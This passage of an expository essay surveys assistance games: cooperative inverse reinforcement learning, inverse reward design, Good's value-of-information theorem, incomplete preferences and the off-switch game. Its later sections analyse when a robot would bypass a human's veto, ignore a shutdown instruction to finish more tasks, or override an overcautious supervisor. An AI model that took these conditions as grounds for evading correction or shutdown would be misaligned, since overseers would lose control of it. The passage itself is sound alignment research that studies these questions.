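Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players can see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule for what to do under each possible θ. The result is a POMDP, the kind of problem Boutilier used for preference elicitation. They proved that this POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states and that the coordinator can match the reward of any pair of strategies in the original game. The players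 therefore have an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

The coordinator still has a huge number of options, |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|. Even if the paperclip game allowed only ten values of θ, the coordinator would choose from 3¹⁰ rules for the human and three actions for the robot, or 177,147 combinations.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids searching through the rules. The method plans backward from the end of the game, so each plan it considers for the robot already includes the robot's response to each human action. Because the human knows θ and the state, the method can calculate the human's best action for each θ directly. It then compares only the robot's actions, and the solution is still optimal.

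In a cooking game where the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants, the new method cut the time to find the best strategy from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds with two ingredients and three recipes. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, and the new one took five seconds. These are small problems, although *AssistanceZero* (2025) later applied the same kind of game at a larger scale.

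### Agreeing on what an action means

The best pair of strategies is the best that the human and robot could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ. In practice, no coordinator exists to arrange that agreement, and nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the coordination problem to later work.

Suppose the human and robot in the paperclip game both follow the opposite convention, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". The human then wastes the first two items, but the robot still makes 90 of the right item. The expected total is 68.28, less than the 69.27 under the original convention, yet neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves that assistance games can have inferior equilibria like this one.

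Mixing the two conventions is much worse. If the human teaches in the natural way and the robot interprets the actions in the opposite way, the expected total falls to 24.80. The robot would do better by ignoring the human and making 50 of each. A robot that expects teaching can therefore learn more from each action, but it can make larger mistakes when it misreads one.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a human and an assistant can learn to coordinate by playing many rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. The paper compares the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

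Russell co-wrote the paper, which gives the first provably efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games. The human's algorithm changes strategy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the hindsight total. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

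If the players start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant, they reach this level faster, and their shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T instead of T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 100 instead of 1,000. These guarantees assume that the human follows the algorithm too. They show that coordination is possible without a coordinator, but not that people would coordinate this way.

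### Experiments with teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching with a simulated robot on a grid. The reward at each square depended on how close it was to several fixed points, each with a random weight between −1 and 1. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself, using the reward it had inferred from the human's steering.

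An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. To produce a teaching demonstration, the researchers chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point, and φ_θ is the value of φ the robot would expect from someone whose reward parameter is θ. The first term favors a path with a high reward, the second favors one that the robot will interpret correctly, and η sets the balance between them. In one example, the resulting path visited both areas of high reward.

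The researchers compared the demonstrations on 500 random reward functions. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. According to Hadfield-Menell's thesis, teaching reduced average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three fixed points and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. With ten points, the average error in the inferred weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot behaved much better even though its estimate of the reward function was still poor. This is encouraging because nobody expects a machine to learn human preferences exactly.

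The robot also learned most when it expected the human to be good but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed the human acted randomly. If it assumed the human acted perfectly, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not tell the robot which was right.

In the cooking game, the human can sometimes show the robot which recipe they want by doing nothing. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, while tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Suppose the human picks at random among the ingredients the recipe needs. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the human prepare bread, it can raise the probability of a sandwich only to 60 percent, because soup needs bread too. In the best solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but the robot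 can infer that the human wants one, because a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

With three ingredients, this solution always produced the right meal, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. In a small pilot study with real people, Malik and colleagues also found some evidence, which they describe as very preliminary, that people do teach a robot this way. In the main experiments, a program played the human and chose its actions by taking the robot's inferences into account, so those results show what teaching can achieve but don't measure how well people teach.

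### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward function instead of demonstrating a task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat even a written reward function as evidence about what the engineer wants. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well on test maps with dirt and grass, but it contains no penalty for lava because she never thought about it.

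The method assumes that engineers tend to write reward functions that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind. If v is the written reward, w the true one and M the training environment, then

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ) | v, M])

Here ξ is the path a robot takes in M when it follows v, φ(ξ) counts features such as squares of grass crossed, and w · φ(ξ) is how good that path really is. A larger β means the robot assumes a more skillful designer. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior, using Bayes' rule, to get probabilities for w.

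Since M contains no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that doesn't. The robot can therefore learn much about grass from her choice, but nothing about lava. A robot that took the written reward literally would miss this difference, because it would treat the zero weight on lava like any other weight.

However, uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves two steps, each worth 1. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut for an expected gain of 2. The researchers therefore had the robot plan for the worst of several reward functions sampled from its probability distribution. In the worst case the shortcut loses 8, so the robot goes around.

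The researchers point out that this rule also makes the robot avoid new things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the better solution.

Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, since the worst outcome of one path means little on its own. The researchers tried several baselines, and the robot's average behavior in the training environment worked best in a preliminary test.

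In the main experiment, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In a test of one kind of reward hacking, lava gave the same reading as the target on one of the robot's two sensors. The cautious robot still went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

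The researchers then removed the robot's ability to recognize lava and gave it 50 measurements of each square instead. The method still worked well when Alice's reward depended directly on these measurements. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes labeled lava as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because the behavior it had to explain was planned with the sorted labels, while the rewards it considered were based on the raw measurements. The method can also fail if none of the reward functions it considers is close to the true one.

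### Preferences in the state of the world

A robot can learn something about what its owner wants before the owner gives it any demonstration or written instruction. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observed that people have already arranged the places where they live and work to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy hallway, people have probably been careful to avoid it.

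Suppose a robot starts with even odds that its owner cares about the vase. An owner who cared would certainly keep it intact. An owner who didn't care would have a 10 percent chance of breaking it each day, so the vase would survive 30 days with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If the vase is still intact after 30 days, then by Bayes' rule the robot should be about 96 percent sure that the owner cares.

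The algorithm generalizes this reasoning. It searches for the reward function that makes the current state most likely, accounting for the ways a person could have acted before the robot arrived. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward the person specified.

They compared it with a robot that followed the specified reward alone and with two robots that had penalties for side effects. One penalty applied to any change in the features of the starting state, and the other to actions that made other states harder to reach:

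| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train in batteries without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
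| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A robot penalized for making changes broke a toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. Another robot inferred a person's preferences from what it found around it. It learned that the person wanted apples picked because two were already in a basket, and that it should keep the train running because the train was running and a battery had been used. General penalties for change can't distinguish these useful changes from harmful ones.

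The robot failed in the last test because the person would never have walked near that vase. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot could learn nothing from its survival. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where the person had started, it considered more explanations for what it saw, including paths that passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

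All of these tests used small grid worlds. The researchers chose the relevant features by hand, and the robot knew how its surroundings worked. The apple test also suggests that a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one its owner asked for.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) includes the basic idea in a wider account of evidence, which treats the state a robot finds as a human choice, alongside corrections and demonstrations. In its example, a robot that finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet. In a later dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues that this evidence is valuable because other methods need a lot of expensive human feedback, even for simple tasks.

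Russell cites the 2019 experiments to support his claim that a robot in an assistance game will generally be "minimally invasive", meaning that it will help people without changing things whose value it doesn't know. He also says that even a robot that knows nothing about human preferences will take actions that give people more options. Shah and colleagues offer a good reason to leave things of unknown value alone: in a place that people have already arranged to their liking, a careless change is more likely to make things worse than better. But their robot broke the distant vase, so a robot can cause harm when its model of the past gives it no reason to think something matters.

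People also like some conditions that they did nothing to bring about. For example, they want oxygen in the atmosphere, but their actions didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want to keep it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but think it could become important for more capable systems.

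## Is objective uncertainty still expected utility maximization?

The robot in the paperclip game never found out exactly how much its human valued paperclips. It worked out an average from what it had seen, calculated what each option was worth on that average and picked the best. This is ordinary expected utility maximization. Robots in assistance games generally choose this way, although the lava-avoiding robot planned for the worst case. Russell's proposal therefore refines expected utility theory rather than replacing it. It changes what the machine's utility depends on and lets the machine learn about this while it works.

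### When the uncertainty makes no difference

Suppose the dinner robot has to bring its owner a hot drink. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting tea and 0.4 to coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot can't find out more, tea has an expected utility of 0.6 and coffee 0.4, so it serves tea. A second robot that was certain of its objective, because its designers had written "tea 0.6, coffee 0.4" into it, would also serve tea.

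Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved that this also holds for tasks with many steps. The value of a policy π is a sum over states, in which each state's reward R(s) counts in proportion to n(s), the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted:

V(π) = Σ n(s) · R(s)

If the robot is unsure of R, the expected value of the policy is Σ n(s) · E[R(s)], because the visits n(s) depend on the policy, not on which reward function is true. The best policy under uncertainty is therefore the best policy for the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a machine to learn a task by watching an expert. Their result let them replace a difficult search for a policy that does well across many possible reward functions with an ordinary planning problem. The engineer in the earlier route planner example used the same shortcut by entering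 10.5 minutes for a road the owner might dislike.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the result to the part of an assistance game in which the robot acts alone. This is why the robot in the paperclip game could act on its average estimate of θ.

The average may be an objective that nobody has. In the drinks example, no possible owner values tea at 0.6 and coffee at 0.4. If hot chocolate were worth 0.7 to both kinds of owner, the robot would serve it, although it is nobody's favorite.

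### What a question is worth

Now suppose the robot can ask which drink the owner wants, but the interruption lowers utility by 0.1. After asking, it will serve the right drink, so asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The second robot would still value tea at 0.6 after hearing the answer, so asking is worth only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it.

| | Serve tea | Serve coffee | Ask, then serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that is unsure which drink is right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
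| Robot with the average as its known objective | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two robots behave identically until a question becomes possible. Then one asks and the other serves tea.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general theorem about the value of free information in a three-page note of 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse could use a probability based only on the jockey, or one based on everything they know about the race. Ayer asked why the second should be a better guide, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good's answer was that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing:

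Σ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Both sums run over the possible pieces of evidence e. On the left, the agent picks the best action a after seeing the evidence, while on the right it picks a single action in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the evidence can still do whatever it would have done without it. In the drinks example, the left side is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 and the right side is 0.6, so the robot should ask if asking the question reduces utility by less than 0.4.

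Others had proved such a result before Good. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey did so in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage gave his own proof in 1954. The proof works for any uncertain fact that affects how good an action is, including what the owner wants to drink, so it applies to machines that are unsure of their objectives, even though none of these writers was writing about such machines.

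The two sides are equal if the same action would be best whatever the evidence is. If the robot mishears the owner 20 percent of the time, it serves the right drink 80 percent of the time, so the question is still worth 0.2 before subtracting the utility lost by asking. If it mishears 45 percent of the time, it should serve tea even when it hears "coffee", so the question is worth nothing. A machine that is very unsure what its owner wants may therefore have no reason to ask if the answer would be too unreliable to change its choice.

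Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes that the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action, and that learning the answer doesn't change the value of the actions. The last assumption fails for someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free, but knowing the villain would spoil the novel. A robot planning a surprise birthday dinner has a similar problem, since asking the owner what to cook ruins the surprise. Schwarz's other counterexamples involve people who have predicted the agent's choices, which is less of a concern for a household robot.

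The theorem also concerns what the agent *expects*, given its own model of the world. A robot that swaps the words for tea and coffee expects 0.9 from asking but gets −0.1, because it loses 0.1 by asking and then serves the wrong drink.

Good's theorem explains why Russell treats information about preferences that arrives at run time as the main difference between his model and the standard one. When such information can arrive, a machine that has averaged over the possible objectives in advance has no reason to look for it.

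### In what sense the objective stays fixed

The robot that asks knows its utility function completely. The function assigns 1 to serving the drink the owner wants and 0 to serving the other one. The robot is unsure only about which drink the owner wants, which is a fact about the owner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this in 2016, when they wrote that the robot should always have "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot is also designed to optimize the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. Yet the first paper ends by recommending that designers put no specific purpose into the machine. This advice is compatible with a fixed objective if "purpose" means the particular things people want, such as tea, and not the general instruction to provide them.

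Russell had already made this distinction in his 2015 answer for Edge, where a robot learns how much its owner wants coffee or tea without coming to want either itself.

So the contrast between a "fixed" and an "uncertain" objective is a little misleading. The standard model and the assistance game both have a fixed top-level objective, but they differ in how much of what people want the designers have to specify in it. This matters when the designers make a mistake. Evidence can correct the robot's belief that its owner prefers tea, but it can't correct the parts of the game that the robot takes as given, such as whose reward counts. If the designers tell the robot to serve only its owner, a guest's obvious dislike of tea will affect what it does only as far as the owner cares about the guest.

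### Was a known objective ever necessary?

Coherence theorems might seem to imply that rationality requires a fixed objective. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, derives expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences. In 1954, Savage proved a more general version that also derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences.

Torsell summarizes Savage's result. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If the set of acts is rich enough and an agent's preferences among them are coherent, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function U, such that

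the agent weakly prefers act A to act B if and only if E[U(A)] ≥ E[U(B)]

with the expectations calculated from P. U is unique except for the choice of its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

This theorem constrains the form of an agent's preferences. It doesn't require the agent to be able to write U down, and it doesn't restrict what the outcomes are about. An outcome can be "the owner gets the drink the owner wants" as well as "the owner gets tea", so the robot that asks can satisfy all of Savage's conditions. AI researchers made an engineering choice, which the theorem didn't require, when they put a designer's guess about people's tastes into the utility function and had the machine treat it as settled.

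Russell's 2015 answer makes this argument informally. He wrote that if a person made terrible decisions and blamed a utility function that came from somewhere else, we would still say it was that person's fault. We expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar point about the claim that capable machines will tend to protect themselves. Self-preservation may help a machine achieve one of its goals, but the machine may also have other goals, such as respecting human preferences. Unless we know what its goals are and how it weighs them, we can't conclude that it will try to preserve itself.

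Under Savage's theorem, every coherent agent still has one fixed utility function, as a defender of the standard model could point out. But in that weak sense, even Obermayer and Muckler's unstable controller has a fixed objective. Russell criticizes objectives that people write down in advance and that leave things out, and the theorem doesn't require such objectives.

A better defense is that the engineering choice was often a good one. Planning while the objective is uncertain takes much more computation, and the mean-reward result identifies cases where the extra computation gains nothing. A GPS device that cannot detect that its driver hates the main road may as well plan with the mean reward. But engineers also decide what a machine can detect, so the lack of evidence is partly their choice. Adding a microphone to a GPS device is hardly worthwhile when only a few minutes are at stake.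 The case for the simpler design is much weaker for a machine that works among people all day and could easily ask them what they want.

Designers who give up the fixed objective also have to choose a common scale for the possible utility functions, because the machine averages over them and Savage's theorem doesn't fix the unit of each one. Suppose the robot's designers decide that the right drink is worth 2 to a coffee drinker and 1 to a tea drinker. With a 0.4 probability that the person drinks coffee and 0.6 that they drink tea, serving coffee without asking is now worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which beats 0.6 for tea. Yet a coffee drinker would make the same choices whether the robot recorded the value of coffee as 1 or 2. The robot can't learn the right scale from those choices, so its designers have to build in an assumption about it.

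### When there may be no preference to find

In the example so far, the owner wants either tea or coffee, and the robot doesn't know which. Some researchers doubt that people always have such a preference, or think that machines would be safer without some preferences. They drop completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Savage's theorem requires this assumption, so these proposals do depart from standard expected utility theory.

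In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions in the strict sense. The argument starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different people. Adding people with less happy but worthwhile lives to a small, very happy population seems to make things no worse. Sharing happiness equally among everyone, at slightly above the new average, then seems to be an improvement. But many people think the result is worse than the original population. These three judgments form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy all of them.

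Assigning probabilities to the possible rankings spreads the conflict across the three judgments but doesn't remove it. Each ranking violates at least one judgment, so the three probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. Eckersley proves more generally that in a circle of n + 1 judgments, at least one is violated with probability 1/(n + 1) or more. Learning from people doesn't avoid the problem if the machine ends up with a single complete ranking, and Eckersley explicitly applies this point to assistance games.

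A second option is a partial ordering, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. The machine then needs another way to choose between them. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, but admits none is ideal.

A machine with probabilities over rankings could take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule depends on how likely an action is to be better, but not on how much better it is. With a margin of 0.3, the machine would always ask about tea and coffee, where the lead is only 0.2, however annoying the question. But it would throw out the chipped bowl from an earlier example without asking, because the bowl is 95 percent likely to be junk. It would do so whether an heirloom would be worth 10 or 10,000, a difference that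 an expected utility maximizer would take into account.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that machines with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. But according to the mean-reward result, a machine that maximizes expected utility and can't learn any more acts exactly like one that is certain of the average objective. If the first conjecture is true of the certain machine, the uncertain one will try to disempower others too. The second conjecture can therefore hold only for machines that expect to learn more or that don't average over objectives.

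The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing some of the machine's preferences. Thorstad sets out the theorem behind this idea. A machine can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. Under six assumptions, it will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. The proof doesn't require numerical utilities. For example, a machine that prefers what it expects without a press has a better chance of getting it if it reduces the chance of a press from 20 percent to 10.

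Completeness isn't one of the six assumptions, and the theorem doesn't cover a machine that lacks a preference between the two prospects. Thornley therefore proposes machines that have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a biscuit, but someone who can't rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea probably still can't if the mountain hotel adds a free breakfast. Likewise, if a machine were indifferent to shutdown, any small advantage of staying on would make it prefer to stay on.

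Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make machines perform worse. Thornley himself proved that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have the preferences that cause the problem. Thorstad also suggests looking at conditional preferences. A dog that has found something disgusting on a walk wants to eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. A natural explanation is that what the dog prefers in general differs from what it prefers once its owner has asked. This can be true even if the dog's preferences are complete.

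In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider a person with incomplete preferences, who has several utility functions and no settled way of weighing them. Suppose a curry scores 9 for taste and 3 for health, and a salad scores 4 and 8. If the person is forced to choose and gives taste a weight of 0.6, the curry wins by 6.6 to 5.6. With a weight of 0.4, the salad wins by 6.4 to 5.4. A person whose weights change from day to day will seem to make mistakes, although they would never pick a dish that was worse on both counts. The researchers prove that a robot which is certain of a single utility function will then stop leaving decisions to this person. They propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once.

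This is a good reason not to force choices, but it doesn't always require the robot to give up expected utility. If the owner has a definite weight tonight, the robot can treat it as another unknown and ask. The case for incomplete preferences is stronger if the owner has no weight, because the robot would then be averaging over possible weights when none is correct.

The same paper also drops the Archimedean property, which in decision theory means roughly that enough small gains can outweigh any large loss. Suppose a machine gets 100 for obeying an instruction to shut down and up to 10 for each task it finishes. It will ignore the instruction if this lets it finish 11 more tasks. An infinite reward for obeying doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so good and bad work would get the same total. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, which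 ranks options first by obedience and uses task rewards only to break ties. If the first number in a pair represents obedience and the second the task reward, (1, 3) ranks below (1, 5) but above (0, 1,000,000).

The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong for many machines. A large enough finite bonus for obeying has the same effect when the tasks' total value is limited, as the three researchers' own results show for a fixed set of tasks. Discounting can also limit the total. If each step is worth at most 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, all future tasks are worth at most 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total, so a bonus of 101 is enough.

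Absolute priorities also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with "do not kill" as its top priority could never drive out to fetch coffee, because every drive has some chance of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues, who raise this example themselves, think an instruction to shut down is easier to put first because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, just as they keep a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

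## When would an uncertain machine let itself be switched off?

One way to make a machine accept shutdown is to make it value obedience above everything else. Russell hopes that the machine's uncertainty about what people want will make this unnecessary. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, works out when that uncertainty would be enough. It quotes Alan Turing, who spoke in 1951 of "turning off the power at strategic moments", and asks whether a capable machine would allow this.

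### One decision and one veto

In the game, a robot is considering a single action and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, who gets utility U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its objective is to maximize the human's utility. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off.

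A robot that decides alone has to make the same choice whatever U turns out to be, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, the human makes the better choice for each value of U, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Waiting is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This is because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, so its average is never below E[U] or 0. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free evidence.

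Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is a robot assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks, Alice will approve with 60 percent probability, and a booking she approves is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking without asking because, in the other 40 percent of cases, her veto prevents an average loss of 20.

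The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between waiting and its next best option. With a rational human, this is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}

or min{18, 8} = 8 for the hotel. Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, despite what the 2020 textbook says. If the robot thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between 10 and 60, it is uncertain, but booking and asking are both worth 35.

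The theorem applies to a single decision in which the human knows U, the value to her of the robot's proposed action, and always allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. If asking her doesn't reduce that value, a robot that maximizes her expected utility never expects to gain by bypassing her. This is true even if the robot's beliefs about U are badly wrong. Suppose it thinks the value to Alice of booking the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90 percent sure she wants it. The expected value is 40 if it books without asking and 40.5 if it asks, so it still asks.

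Waiting for Alice's decision is worthwhile only if that decision depends on U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, might switch the robot off while it waits, waiting can't be better than both acting and switching itself off. A robot can therefore have a good reason to protect itself from lightning but not from Alice, because her decision depends on U.

The "off switch" here is also only a veto over one proposed action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models shutdown more directly by adding a shutdown instruction to the assistance game and letting the robot block or cause its own shutdown.

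### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. She then approves a good hotel with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

With an error rate e of 10 percent, asking is worth 15.4. Asking beats booking at once as long as e is below 8/26, or about 31 percent.

If Alice says yes, asking first and booking at once have the same result, so asking matters only if she says no. The robot should therefore ask if a "no" would lead it to expect a bad booking. At an error rate of 31 percent, a "no" is such weak evidence that the robot would expect the booking to be worth about 0, which is why the limit is there.

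Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A β close to 0 describes a nearly perfect human, and a very large one describes someone who decides by tossing a coin. With β = 10, Alice approves a hotel worth 10 to her 73 percent of the time and approves one worth 50 over 99 percent of the time. Across the range from −40 to 60, she errs about 14 percent of the time. If her errors were unrelated to the stakes, this would reduce the value of asking to about 14.4. Asking is worth about 16.5 because she errs mostly when little is at stake.

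If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own choice. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. The robot should wait if the first term is larger, which requires enough uncertainty and a human who is good enough at telling good actions from bad ones. If σ is 0, the robot defers only to a perfectly rational human. The four researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off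 switch.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' calculations, a robot with a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both the normal distribution and the formula for human error. It proves that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. If Alice rejects good hotels with probability r and approves bad ones with probability b, asking is worth 18(1 − r) − 8b.

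Approving bad hotels and rejecting good ones affect the robot's choice differently. If Alice approves every hotel, asking her is worth 10, the same as booking at once, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. If she rejects every bad hotel but also half of the good ones, asking is worth 9, and the robot books without her. A robot that expects its action to be good will therefore bypass an overcautious supervisor more readily than a careless one. This is awkward because people often want a supervisor to be cautious.

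### Should a robot follow orders?

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits has to accept the human's decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that can disobey. The human orders an action at each step, and the robot uses the orders to estimate the human's reward function and decide whether to obey. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

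"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If the human is not, the robot does better by ignoring some orders, and in the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for the human. When the human is less rational, the robot eventually gains more from its independence, but it learns what the human wants more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

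These results assume that the robot's model of the human is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that had the wrong list of features the human might care about. A robot whose list was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually did as well as possible. It is therefore safer for designers to include too many features than too few.

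A maximum likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks the reward function that makes the human's orders most probable. This is a cruder way of learning, but it has two safety properties that the theoretically best robot lacks. The robot follows the first order it gets as long as some possible reward function would make that order the best one, and it chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about how error-prone the human is.

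Milli and colleagues used this to detect features missing from a robot's model. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking how often it would have obeyed a first order if it had followed its model. If that rate was well below 100%, the model was probably missing features, so the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

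### A robot that ignores the answer

Even a small chance of human error can stop a confident robot from deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, returns to the robot that thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. If she gives a misleading answer with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Booking at once is worth 40, so asking is better only if e is below about 1.2 percent.

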